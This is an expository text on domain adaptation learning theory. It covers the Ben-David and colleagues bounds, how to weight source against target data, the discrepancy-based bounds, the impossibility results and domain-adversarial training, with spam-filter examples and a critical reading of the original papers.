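An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 9.7 plus three other terms places no limit on the target error. With a million inputs per domain, the 9.7 term falls to about 0.86, which leaves only 0.14 for the source error, the divergence and λ together before the bound exceeds 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take roughly 98 million inputs per domain.

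This term is twice as large as necessary. The theorem contains half the divergence, so it requires only half the sampling lemma's margin, but the printed version keeps the full margin. Replacing the 4 in front of the root with a 2 reduces the term to about 4.9 at 5,000 inputs and 0.43 at a million. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 23 million inputs, which is still far more than most projects have.

The source error also has a margin, because in practice we estimate it from labelled examples. For 2,500 labelled emails and the same classifiers, the standard single-domain bound adds another 2.3.

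The 2d under the root also needs a better justification than the paper gives. Ben-David and colleagues argue that the VC dimension of HΔH is at most twice that of H, because a small network of linear threshold units can represent each disagreement. This reasoning is about linear classifiers, and the claim is false for classes in general. One counterexample uses five inputs, where H picks out every set of at most two of them, except that {1, 2, 3} replaces {1, 2}. This class has VC dimension 2, but its disagreements include all 32 subsets of the five inputs, so HΔH has VC dimension 5. *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) quotes a general result for unions of k sets that allows a factor of 2k log(3k), which is well above 2 when k = 2.

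The theorem doesn't depend on the claim. The sampling lemma uses only the number of ways a class can divide 2m′ inputs. Each disagreement comes from a pair of classifiers in H, so this number for HΔH is at most the square of the number for H. The square is about (2m′)^(2d), and its logarithm is the 2d ln(2m′) in the theorem.

The bound is looser for neural networks, since their VC dimension grows with the number of parameters. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) reviewed 25 adaptation bounds and listed the 2010 bound as intractable for neural networks. Computing it requires searching all pairs of networks for the largest gap, which nobody can do.

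Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four other bounds on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The conditions were favourable: both domains had the same labelling rule, and every input possible in the target was also possible in the source. All four bounds were above 1 at first, and the sampling terms accounted for much of the excess. These terms depend on how far training moves the network's weights from a starting distribution. When they centred that distribution on a network already trained for one pass over part of the data, some of the bounds fell below 1. This suggests that much of the looseness comes from estimating with finite samples rather than from the change of domain.

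Most researchers therefore use Theorem 2 without its sampling term, to explain why adaptation succeeds or fails. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, still uses the theorem to introduce adaptation bounds.

### Combining source and target labels

Suppose the new user has marked a few messages by hand. How much should these count against the much larger collection from the old users? Let the training set contain m labelled examples, of which a fraction β come from the target. The learner chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and picks the classifier ĥ that minimises

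ε̂_α(h) = α ε̂_T(h) + (1 − α) ε̂_S(h),

where the hats mark errors on the training examples. With α = β, every example has the same weight.

A larger α makes the training objective resemble the target error more closely. Subtracting the two, and using h* as in the proof of Theorem 2, gives

| ε_α(h) − ε_T(h) | = (1 − α) | ε_S(h) − ε_T(h) | ≤ (1 − α) ( ½ d_{HΔH}(D_S, D_T) + λ ).

But a large α also makes the result depend on few examples. The sampling margin contains the factor

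√( α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β) ),

which is smallest, at 1, when α = β. With 250 target and 2,500 source examples, it rises to 1.7 at α = 0.5 and 3.3 at α = 1.

Theorem 3 combines the two effects. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(h_T*) + 4 √( α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β) ) · √( (2d ln(2(m+1)) + 2 ln(8/δ)) / m ) + 2(1 − α) ( ½ d̂_{HΔH} + 4 √( (2d ln(2m′) + ln(8/δ)) / m′ ) + λ ).

The ideal target classifier h_T* is the one in H with the smallest target error, whatever its source error. The proof compares ĥ with it in five steps:

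- Replace the target error of ĥ with its weighted error, at the cost of (1 − α)(½ d_{HΔH} + λ).
- Replace the weighted error with the error on the training examples, at the cost of a sampling margin.
- Replace ĥ with h_T*, which costs nothing because ĥ has the smallest weighted training error in H.
- Return from the training examples to the weighted error, for a second sampling margin.
- Return from the weighted error to the target error of h_T*, for a second (1 − α)(½ d_{HΔH} + λ).

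The ideal joint hypothesis h* appears only in the two conversions between domains. One conversion is for ĥ and the other is for h_T*, which is why the last bracket has a factor of 2.

At α = 1 the last part vanishes, leaving an ordinary bound for target data. At α = 0 the bound counts the change of domain twice because it compares ĥ with h_T*. It is therefore not quite identical to Theorem 2 with an estimated source error, although Ben-David and colleagues describe it that way. In the five-score example with unlimited data, Theorem 3 gives 0 + 2(0.4 + 0.2) = 1.2 for h_3, twice the 0.6 from Theorem 2.

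The 2010 paper also extends the analysis to several sources in a way the 2007 version did not. Each source j has its own ideal joint hypothesis, with joint error λ_j, and its own divergence from the target. Apart from the sampling terms, the bound adds the sum over j of α_j(2λ_j + d_{HΔH}(D_j, D_T)) to the target error of h_T*. All the λ_j can be zero even if no single classifier suits every source.

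Suppose each message in two sources contains exactly one of the words "free" and "offer". "Free" marks spam in the first source and "offer" marks it in the second, while target messages contain both words (spam) or neither. A filter that looks for "free" then makes no errors on the first source or the target, and one that looks for "offer" makes none on the second source or the target. The two filters always disagree on the sources and never on the target, so the divergence between each source and the target takes its maximum value of 2. The conflict between the sources now appears in the divergences instead of the joint error.

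### The best weight

As a function of α, the bound in Theorem 3 has two parts that depend on the weight. One is proportional to the square-root factor, and the other falls in a straight line as α rises. Let A stand for the last bracket, which includes the divergence and λ. Ben-David and colleagues approximate the complexity term by √(d/m), dropping constants and logarithms, and set D = √d / A. With m_T target and m_S source examples, the weight that minimises the bound is then

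α* = 1 if m_T ≥ D², and otherwise

α* = ( m_T / (m_T + m_S) ) · ( 1 + m_S / √( D²(m_S + m_T) − m_S m_T ) ).

The fraction in front of the bracket is β, the value of α that weights all examples equally. If the domains are identical and λ = 0, then A is 0, D is infinite, and α* = β. Otherwise the bracket exceeds 1, and each target example gets more weight than a source example.

Once m_T reaches D² = d/A², the source data should get no weight. The paper's illustration uses d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, a value from its experiments with DVD and clothing reviews, which gives a threshold of 1,601 / 0.715² ≈ 3,130 target examples. Beyond that threshold, using even an infinite amount of source data would make the bound worse, because adding source examples cannot remove the bias they introduce.

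This number depends heavily on the approximation. If we keep the theorem's constants and logarithms and use the same A, the threshold is at least 336,000 target examples, more than a hundred times higher. So the prediction that a threshold exists is more reliable than the prediction of where it is.

Ben-David and colleagues' formula always gives the source data some weight when there are fewer than D² target examples, since setting the second expression for α* equal to 1 and simplifying gives m_T = D². The formula therefore does not support the second threshold they describe, below which a small amount of source data is not worth using even when target labels are scarce. When there are very few source examples, α* is close to 1 mainly because nearly all the training data already come from the target.

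### The Amazon review experiments

Blitzer and colleagues also used their Amazon reviews to test how the error depends on α, and the 2010 paper repeats the test. The reviews came from the data of Dredze and Pereira. The task was to predict whether a review was positive (4 or 5 stars) or negative (1 or 2 stars), so the researchers discarded 3-star reviews. They described each review by how often the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs appeared in it, and trained linear classifiers. Clothing was again the target, with the same four sources.

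For each combination of source and sample sizes, they trained classifiers with different values of α and plotted the error on clothing reviews against α. Next to each plot they drew the curve

f(α) = √( (C/m) · ( α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β) ) ) + (1 − α) ζ,

where C stands in for the VC dimension and ζ is the estimated distance between the domains. This curve is a much simplified version of Theorem 3. It leaves out λ and most of the constants and logarithms. The researchers obtained ζ from a linear domain classifier, which underestimates the divergence.

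The curve also omits the theorem's sampling term for the divergence. The 2010 paper justifies this by saying that the unlabelled samples are large, but each domain had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews, and at that size the term is 9 or more.

Three series of plots each varied one quantity:

- **Distance:** 2,500 source reviews and 1,000 clothing reviews, with each of the four sources in turn.
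- **Target labels:** 2,500 DVD reviews with 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 clothing reviews.
- **Source labels:** 2,500 clothing reviews with 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,500 DVD reviews.

The first series is the one in which more distant sources led to higher error. In the second, additional clothing labels lowered the error and moved the best α upwards. The formula for α*, with ζ = 0.715 in place of A, also gives a steady rise:

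| Clothing reviews | Share of training data, β | Best weight, α* | Weight of one clothing review relative to one DVD review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 5.4 |

The third series examined whether source data stop being useful. With 2,500 clothing reviews, the researchers found that training on these alone worked best, however many DVD reviews were available. They present this as evidence for the threshold, but 2,500 is below the calculated 3,130, and with 2,500 DVD reviews the formula still gives an α* of 0.91. The result fits the general prediction that distant source data lose their value, but it does not confirm the calculated threshold. For kitchen appliances, the closest source, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 14,200 clothing reviews.

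Ben-David and colleagues write that the calculated curves are "not meant to be numerical proxies for the true error" and compare only their shape with that of the test error curves. In every pair of plots, both curves were roughly convex, and the α that minimised the calculated curve also gave a low test error. Blitzer and colleagues point out that they could have put the minimum anywhere by choosing a different C for each curve, so they used C = 1,600 for all twelve.

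A convex curve alone is weak evidence for the theorem, because almost any account of the trade-off between a few relevant examples and many less relevant ones would predict that the error falls and then rises as α increases. The ordering by distance and the movement of the best α are more specific predictions, though they were tested on only one target and four sources. The joint error might also have been larger for the more distant sources, which would have produced the same ordering.

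The experiments did not measure that joint error, λ. The researchers expected it to be negligible, and they noted that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. But they had labelled clothing reviews in these experiments. The combined error of any one classifier on both domains is at least λ, so they could have estimated an upper bound on λ by training a classifier on both sets of labels and testing it on held-out reviews.

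## Why the bound is stated relative to an ideal classifier, 2009 to 2012

Theorem 2 bounds the target error by comparing every classifier with h*, which nobody can identify without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues explained this choice in 2010. They worked in an *agnostic* setting, meaning they assumed no particular relationship between the source and target distributions. An absolute bound, such as an error of at most 5%, would need such an assumption. Without one, they write, their bounds "must be relative to the error of some benchmark predictor".

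Ordinary learning theory also compares a learner with the best classifier in H, but within a single domain. Its agnostic guarantees bound how far the learner's error can exceed the lowest error in H, but they don't bound that lowest error itself. In domain adaptation, the labels come from one domain and error is measured in another, so the reference classifier has to do well in both.

In the proof, comparing h with the ideal classifier h* leaves λ as the only term that requires target labels. Because h* belongs to H, the HΔH-divergence limits how much the disagreement between h and h* can change from source to target, even though h* is unknown, and that divergence doesn't depend on labels.

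The ideal classifier h* also replaces an assumption about the two labelling rules, f_S and f_T. The bound with the L1 divergence added the average difference between them. The joint error λ is less demanding, because it compares each rule with h* only on inputs from that rule's own domain. Suppose office mail is all in English, home mail is all in French, and half of each is spam. The office staff would mark any French message as spam, and the home user would mark any English one, so the two rules differ on half of the mail in each domain. A filter that recognises spam in both languages could still classify every message that actually arrives correctly, and λ would be 0. Conversely, if both domains share one labelling rule but no classifier in H comes close to it, the label difference is 0 and λ is large.

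Ben-David and colleagues write that the ideal joint hypothesis "explicitly embodies our notion of adaptability". If it performs poorly, they say, we cannot expect to find a good target classifier by minimising the source error. A short argument makes this exact. By the definition of λ, ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ λ for every h in H. Together with Theorem 2, without its sampling term, this gives

λ − ε_S(h) ≤ ε_T(h) ≤ λ + ε_S(h) + ½ d_{HΔH}(D_S, D_T).

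A classifier in H that makes no mistakes on the source therefore has a target error of at least λ and at most λ plus half the divergence. In the five-score example, h_3 has a target error of 0.2, and these limits are 0.2 and 0.6. If λ were 0.4, every classifier in H that fits the source perfectly would mislabel at least 40% of target inputs. A classifier that does badly on the source could still do well on the target, but a learner with only source labels would have no reason to choose it.

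### Two ideal classifiers instead of one

Other references are possible, and each leaves a different quantity unknown.

| Reference | Sets that the distance must cover | Unknown without target labels |
|---|---|---|
| True target labelling function f_T | All sets | Difference between f_S and f_T |
| Ideal joint hypothesis h* | Disagreements within H | λ |
| Best source classifier h_S* and best target classifier h_T* | Disagreements within H | Disagreement between h_S* and h_T*, and the target error of h_T* |

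Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, used the pair in the last row. Here h_S* is the classifier in H with the lowest source error. They measured the change of domain by the *discrepancy distance*,

disc(D_S, D_T) = max_{h,h′∈H} | ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′) |.

For classification, this is half the HΔH-divergence. The definition also works with other loss functions, so it covers tasks such as predicting a price, where ε(h, h′) is the average loss between the predictions of h and h′. The bound requires the loss to be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. Absolute error meets both conditions, but squared error violates the triangle inequality. The squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, which is more than the sum of the squared errors between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2, which is 2.

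Mansour and colleagues used *Rademacher complexity* instead of the VC dimension to estimate the distance from samples. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best function in a class can match labels assigned to the sampled inputs by coin toss. A class that matches random labels well needs more data. Because this measure depends on the inputs collected, it can give a smaller sampling margin when the data have a simple structure. It does not make the search over pairs of classifiers any easier.

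Their bound compares h with h_S*, then h_S* with h_T*, and finally h_T* with the true labels. Two triangle inequalities on the target give

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h, h_S*) + ε_T(h_S*, h_T*) + ε_T(h_T*).

Both h and h_S* belong to H, so the first term differs from its source counterpart by at most the discrepancy:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h, h_S*) + disc(D_S, D_T) + ε_T(h_S*, h_T*) + ε_T(h_T*).

The printed theorem has the term ε_S(h_S*, h_T*), but its proof ends with ε_T(h_S*, h_T*). Both versions are correct. The theorem's version follows from comparing h with h_T* on the target, using the discrepancy to move that comparison to the source, and then applying the triangle inequality through h_S*.

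In the five-score example, h_3 is the best source filter and h_4 is the best target filter. The bound for h_3 is 0 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6, the same as in Theorem 2. The two bounds are also equal for the other five filters, because h_3 is identical to the source labelling rule, so its disagreement with any filter equals that filter's source error.

### When each bound is tighter

Changing only the labels in the example separates the two bounds. In each row below, h is the filter with the lowest source error.

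| Labels | True target error | Bound with h* | Bound with h_S* and h_T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old users flag 3 and above, new user flags 4 and above | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The same, but each label has a 10% chance of being reversed | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Old users flag only 5, new user flags 2 and above | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

In the second row no filter can have an error below 10%. Theorem 2 includes this unavoidable error three times, once in the source error of h and twice in λ, while the 2009 bound includes it once. Mansour and colleagues call this the main advantage of their bound. The difference is clearest when the two domains are identical. If the best classifier then has an error of 10%, Theorem 2 bounds its target error at 30%, and the 2009 bound puts the limit at 10%.

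They also show that when one classifier h* is best in both domains, the 2009 bound is never larger than the bound in Theorem 2. The 2009 bound then contains ε_S(h, h*) where Theorem 2 contains ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*), and by the triangle inequality the first is at most the second.

Theorem 2 gives the smaller bound in the third row. A filter that flags 3 and above falls between the two rules and has a source error of 0.3 and a target error of 0.1, so λ is 0.4. The 2009 bound cannot use an intermediate filter, so it includes the whole disagreement between h_S* and h_T*, which is 0.6. In general, if both labelling rules belong to H, Theorem 2 is never the larger bound, because h_S* is a candidate for h* and its combined error is ε_T(h_S*, h_T*).

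Mansour and colleagues therefore call the bounds incomparable in general. In their most extreme example in favour of the 2009 bound, H contains a single classifier h and both domains share a labelling function. Their bound is then ε_T(h) + disc, while Theorem 2 gives ε_T(h) + 2ε_S(h) + disc, which exceeds three times the target error whenever the source error is higher than the target error. (The paper prints this condition the other way round.) The example is less persuasive than it looks, because with one classifier in H the discrepancy is 0 and the 2009 bound reduces to ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h).

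The 2009 bound is also looser than necessary for h_S*, the classifier that a learner is most likely to choose. If h = h_S*, the first term of the chain is 0 on the target, so there is no disagreement to carry over to the source and the discrepancy is unnecessary. The remaining terms are ε_T(h_S*, h_T*) + ε_T(h_T*), which sum to 0.2 in the original example, the true target error. Computing this sum also requires target labels, since h_T* is unknown.

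*A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) shows that many measures of how closely two domains are related implicitly bound the same quantities, which it calls moduli of transfer. These describe, roughly, how target error falls as source error falls.

Mansour and colleagues also considered a more practical reference, the predictor that the same algorithm would have returned if trained on labelled target data. For support vector machines and similar methods, they showed that the losses of this predictor and the source-trained predictor differ by at most a constant times √(disc/μ) at every input. Here disc is the discrepancy between the two samples, and μ is the strength of the penalty on complex predictors. The result assumes that f_T belongs to H and agrees with the source labels on the source sample, so the bound needs no term for the error of an ideal classifier.

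This result motivated weighting the source examples to make the discrepancy as small as possible. For classifiers that compare a single number with a threshold, the best weight for each source example is the share of target examples that lie between it and the next source example. But if 30% of target examples lie in a stretch with no source examples, no weighting can bring the discrepancy below 0.3.

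In the five-score example, multiplying the source probabilities by 1/3, 1/3, 1, 3 and 3 reproduces the target distribution exactly. This reduces the discrepancy to 0 and the bound for h_3 from 0.6 to 0.2. The classifier h_3 still fits the source labels best, so reweighting tightens the bound without changing the choice of classifier or its target error of 0.2.

### Small divergence without small joint error

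Both bounds cover a learner that trains on source labels alone and uses the target inputs only to compute a guarantee. In his 2012 talk *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David called such learners conservative and said that results about them answer the question "When is domain adaptation not needed?" A learner that also used the target inputs during training might conceivably avoid the divergence term or λ.

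Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that it cannot do so in general. Their learner is any function that takes m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs and returns a classifier, which may lie outside H. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's target error is at most ε above the lowest target error in H. A set of conditions *suffices* for domain adaptation if one learner succeeds on every problem that meets them, with sample sizes that depend only on ε and δ. A condition on a quantity such as λ requires it to be below some positive threshold, which may also depend on ε and δ.

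The first construction keeps the divergence small. Suppose that emails have suspicion scores from 0 to 199. Source emails have only odd scores, and none of them are spam. Target emails have only even scores. Within each domain, all of its possible scores are equally likely. H contains the threshold filters, including the one that flags everything and the one that flags nothing. In any block of consecutive scores, the numbers of odd and even scores differ by at most one, so half the HΔH-divergence is only 0.01.

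Suppose that every target email is spam in one possible world and none is in another. Covariate shift holds in both, because a single labelling rule can give one answer for odd scores and another for even scores. The learner receives the same kind of data in both worlds, with odd scores labelled "not spam" and even scores unlabelled. Any classifier it returns labels each target email correctly in one world and wrongly in the other. Its target errors in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more.

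Therefore, in one of the two worlds, the learner's target error is at least ½ with probability at least ½, however much data it has, even though H contains a perfect target filter in each world. The joint error λ is 1 if all target emails are spam and 0 if none is. A learner that knew λ was small could conclude that no target email is spam, but neither sample contains that information.

### Small joint error without small divergence

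The second construction keeps λ small and makes the divergence large. It is based on a pair of examples that Ben-David, Luu and colleagues use to test reweighting. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each classifier in H outputs 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The source is uniform over the whole range, with all labels 1 except between 0.85 and 0.95, where they are 0. The target is uniform between 0.95 and 1, with labels either all 1 or all 0.

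The best source classifier has its threshold at 0.85. It errs only on source inputs above 0.95, so its source error is 0.05, and it predicts 0 on every target input. Reweighting moves nearly all the weight to source inputs above 0.95, where the source labels are 1, so the learner predicts 1 on every target input.

| | Target labels all 1 | Target labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the HΔH-divergence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
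| Joint error λ | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Target error after ordinary training | 1 | 0 |
| Target error after reweighting | 0 | 1 |

The learner has the same data in both cases, but reweighting fixes a complete failure in the first and causes one in the second. In the second case, reweighting reduces the bound's divergence term to almost zero, but the joint error λ rises from 0.05 to nearly 1 because every reweighted source label contradicts the target label for the same kind of input.

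When the target labels are all 0, they conflict with the source labels above 0.95, so covariate shift does not hold. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues restore it by placing source and target inputs on alternating points in that stretch, such as the odd and even scores. The two cases then share the same source distribution, source labels and target input distribution, and λ is at most 0.10 in both. The learner's target errors in the two cases still sum to 1. Narrowing the stretch makes λ as small as desired, so covariate shift and a small λ together do not guarantee a low target error either.

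### What "necessary" means

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that if we assume covariate shift and only one of two further conditions, a small divergence or a small λ, no learner succeeds on all the problems that remain. They summarise this more strongly, saying that both conditions are necessary for domain adaptation, and Redko and colleagues repeat that summary in their survey.

Individual problems with a large divergence or a large λ may still be easy. Half the divergence is 0.95 in both columns of the table, and in each column either ordinary training or reweighting reaches a target error of 0. When every target email is spam, λ is 1, but a learner that always answers "spam" makes no mistakes. If the target labels are the reverse of the source labels and the learner knows this, it can train on the source and reverse its answers. The theorems show only that each learner fails under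 some labelling rule, which can depend on the learner.

Under covariate shift, a small L1 divergence can also take the place of a condition on λ. The target error of any classifier then differs from its source error by at most ½d₁, so with unlimited source data a learner that minimises the source error within H has a target error of at most ε_T(h_T*) + d₁. The odd and even scores do not contradict this, because their L1 divergence is 2, the maximum. The learner fails on them only because threshold filters can't tell odd from even. A small L1 divergence is a stronger assumption, however, and samples of ordinary size cannot confirm it.

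*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) states the result more carefully than many later works. It describes guarantees of target accuracy as impossible "without further assumptions", then looks for assumptions that make them possible.

Small divergence and small λ together are enough for low target error, even with a conservative learner. With unlimited source data, the learner can choose the classifier in H with the lowest source error, which is at most the source error of h* and therefore at most λ. Theorem 2 then limits its target error to 2λ + ½d_{HΔH}. If λ is 0.02 and half the divergence is 0.03, the target error is at most 7%. This argument does not assume covariate shift, so that assumption is unnecessary when the other two conditions hold. Covariate shift also cannot replace either condition.

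*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) measures difficulty by how uncertain the target labels remain after the learner has seen both samples. It calculates this from a probability distribution over possible labelling rules instead of taking the worst case over them. The paper proves that this uncertainty gives a lower bound on any learner's error. If the two worlds with odd and even scores are equally likely in advance, they stay equally likely after any amount of data, so the uncertainty never falls.

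### How much data a favourable case can require

In the example with odd and even scores, none of the source inputs occur in the target, which could explain the failure. Ben-David and Urner therefore examined problems in which the source covers the target well in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012). They measured this coverage with the *weight ratio* C, which for a finite set of inputs is the smallest ratio of source probability to target probability among inputs that occur in the target.

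Under covariate shift, a mistake on any input counts in both domains, and its source probability is at least C times its target probability. Therefore

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) / C.

With C = ½, a source error of 1% guarantees a target error of at most 2%. This inequality contains neither a divergence nor an ideal classifier. If the learner knows a class of finite VC dimension that contains a perfect source classifier, it can bring the source error close to 0 and, as Ben-David noted in his talk, needs no target data. Without knowing such a class, the learner may need an enormous number of labels to reach a low source error.

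Ben-David and Urner constructed a case where the learner instead knows a great deal about the target. Suppose there are n possible emails, half of them spam and half legitimate, and the learner does not know which are which. Source emails come from all n with equal probability. Target emails come from only one of the halves, so they are either all spam or all legitimate.

The learner knows that all target emails have the same label, so one labelled target email would reveal the labels of the rest. The weight ratio is ½ and covariate shift holds. For the class H that contains only "always spam" and "never spam", the HΔH-divergence is 0, because these two classifiers disagree on every email in both domains. One of them has a target error of 0, but each is wrong about half of the source emails, so λ, the only unfavourable quantity, is ½.

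Without target labels, the learner's only clue is an email that occurs in both samples, because its source label reveals the label of the whole target. As with shared birthdays in a group of people, repeats are unlikely until the number of draws approaches the square root of the number of possibilities. If no email occurs twice, the samples look the same whichever half the target comes from, and the learner can only guess. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, gives the full proof. For ε + δ < ½, no learner can reach a target error of ε with probability 1 − δ on all such problems if the number s of source examples and the number t of target inputs satisfy

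s + t < min{ √(n ln 2), √(n ln(1/(2(ε + δ)))) } − 1.

With ε = δ = 0.1 and a million possible emails, the limit is about 830 examples. For the 2^100 possible emails in the earlier example with 100 words, it is about 940 trillion.

The problem remains even if we assume that similar inputs have the same label. Urner extends the result to inputs with d features between 0 and 1, where inputs with different labels must be at least 1/L apart. The n in the formula then becomes (L + 1)^d. For L = 3 and 20 features, with the same ε and δ, the learner needs more than 870,000 examples in total.

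Most of these examples can be unlabelled. Ben-David and Urner give a learner that discards every source example whose input is not in the target sample, then picks the classifier in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the rest. It works for any finite set of inputs if the weight ratio is positive and H contains a perfect target classifier. The number of source labels it needs depends on the VC dimension of H, the weight ratio and the desired accuracy, but not on n. Unlabelled target inputs can therefore replace source labels, but a conservative learner cannot use them.

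In Urner's version, the number of unlabelled target inputs that guarantees success is 2n ln(3n/δ)/ε, which is still about 344 million for a million possible emails and the same ε and δ. Ben-David and Urner describe their upper bounds as almost matching the lower ones, but here the upper bound is about 344 million and the lower bound is 830. The case above takes far fewer inputs than the general guarantee, because 2,000 emails from each domain would give about four matching pairs on average, and one match is enough.

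In other cases, the learner needs a few target inputs even when it is given every label. Urner considers a learner that has to return a *half-space*, a classifier that assigns 1 to points on one side of a flat boundary and 0 to points on the other. The source consists of three equally likely points in a row, labelled 1, 0 and 1. No half-space labels all three correctly. The target contains the middle point and one of the end points, each with probability ½, and for each possible pair some half-space labels both points correctly. The source data does not show which end point is in the target, so for one of the two targets, a learner with only source data will have an error of at least ½ with probability at least ½. A single end point among the unlabelled target inputs would be enough to identify the right half-space.

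## Training networks to shrink the bound, 2014 to 2020

Without target labels, a learner can't reduce target error directly, but it can estimate two of the bound's three terms, the source error and the divergence. A neural network can learn features that make both small. In *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014), Ajakan, Germain and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, usually called DANN.

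### A network trained against a domain classifier

The network has three parts. A feature extractor R computes the representation, and a label classifier h and a domain classifier c both make their predictions from it. Let h∘R stand for applying R first and then h. Training looks for

min_{R,h} max_c [ L_label(h∘R) − w · L_domain(c∘R) ].

L_label is the average loss on labelled source examples, and L_domain is the domain classifier's average loss on source inputs plus its average loss on target inputs. The loss on one input is ln(1/q), where q is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The weight w sets how much L_domain counts relative to L_label.

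Because L_domain has a minus sign, maximising over c makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible. Minimising over R moves the representation towards features from which c can't distinguish the domains.

| Term of the bound | What stands for it in training |
|---|---|
| Source error | L_label |
| Divergence between the domains | −L_domain, for the best c |
| Joint error λ | Nothing |

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) made this easy to run with standard software. Networks learn by passing gradients, which measure how each weight affects the loss, backwards through their layers. A *gradient reversal layer* between R and c leaves the features unchanged going forward and multiplies the gradient by −w going back. One ordinary training step then improves the domain classifier and makes the features harder for it to classify by domain.

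Ajakan and colleagues justify the method with the 2006 bound, which contains the H-divergence and does not always hold. The longer *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* gives the same justification and adds the condition that the class of domain classifiers must include every function the label classifier could compute. Under the corrected bound, the domain classifier would also have to represent every disagreement between two label classifiers.

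The first experiment used a toy problem in which the source data formed two interlocking crescents, one for each label. The target data were the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some target points, while DANN classified all points in both domains correctly.

The improvement on real data was small. Ajakan and colleagues used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, which give twelve pairs of source and target. They trained each network on 2,000 labelled source reviews, and gave DANN 2,000 unlabelled target reviews as well. Averaged over the pairs, DANN's target error was 23.4%, against 23.7% for the same network without the domain term. DANN did better on eight pairs, equally well on three and worse on one. The researchers chose settings such as w using 100 labelled target reviews, which would not be available to a learner without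 target labels.

Changing the input features helped much more. Ajakan and colleagues tried features from a denoising autoencoder, a model that learns to reconstruct texts from damaged copies, and the average error was 19.1% for the ordinary network and 18.3% for DANN. Yet a domain classifier could separate the domains more easily with these features than with the original words. Ajakan and colleagues remark that this seems to contradict the theory, but it is consistent with the bound, which also contains λ, because better features can lower λ by more than they raise the divergence.

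### The joint error depends on the features

For a fixed representation R, Theorem 2 applies to the features as it would to any other inputs. Leaving out the sampling term,

ε_T(h∘R) ≤ ε_S(h∘R) + ½ d_{HΔH}(D̃_S, D̃_T) + λ_R,

where D̃_S and D̃_T are the distributions of the features and λ_R is the smallest joint error of any classifier in H that uses them. If R never changed, λ_R would be a constant and training could ignore it. But DANN changes R at every step, so λ_R changes too, and nothing in the objective keeps it small.

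Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, showed that fixing R affects the divergence and λ in opposite ways. Fixing R restricts the network to a subset of the classifiers h∘R that it could form with any R and any h. The divergence is the largest gap in disagreement over the available classifiers, so restricting them lowers it or leaves it unchanged. The term λ is the smallest joint error over the same classifiers, so the restriction raises it or leaves it unchanged.

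*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which λ rises as far as possible. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½ and label 0 below. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −½ and 3/2 labels every source and target input correctly, so λ = 0 if H contains such intervals.

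Now let R add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. (A single function can do this, by treating numbers above and below 0 differently.) Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so they are perfectly aligned, but their labels are opposite:

| Feature value | Source label | Target label |
|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Above ½ | 1 | 0 |

Whatever label a classifier gives to a feature value, it is wrong in exactly one domain. Since both domains have the same distribution of features,

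ε_S(h∘R) + ε_T(h∘R) = 1 for every h.

A classifier that is perfect on the source is therefore wrong on every target input. The bound still holds. For a classifier with no source errors, it is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 on the original inputs, because the domains don't overlap and half the divergence is 1. On the aligned features it is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Training has reduced the divergence term, which the learner can measure, from 1 to 0, but the ideal classifier's combined error, which the learner can't measure, has risen from 0 to 1.

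Folding the number line at ½, with R(x) = 3/2 − |x − ½|, would have worked. This representation also makes both domains uniform between 0 and 1, but it puts label 1 above ½ in both. The source error and the divergence are zero for both representations, so minimizing them doesn't favor the one that succeeds over the one that fails completely. As in the impossibility theorems, choosing correctly requires information about the target labels.

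Johansson and colleagues give an example in which the network only has to select a feature. In email terms, suppose an email is spam exactly when it contains a link. Every source email contains either a link or an attachment but not both, while every target email contains both or neither. Half the emails in each domain contain links and half contain attachments, so each feature is perfectly aligned. A network that keeps only the link makes no mistakes. One that keeps only the attachment can also be perfect on the source, by marking emails without attachments as spam, but it then misclassifies every target email.

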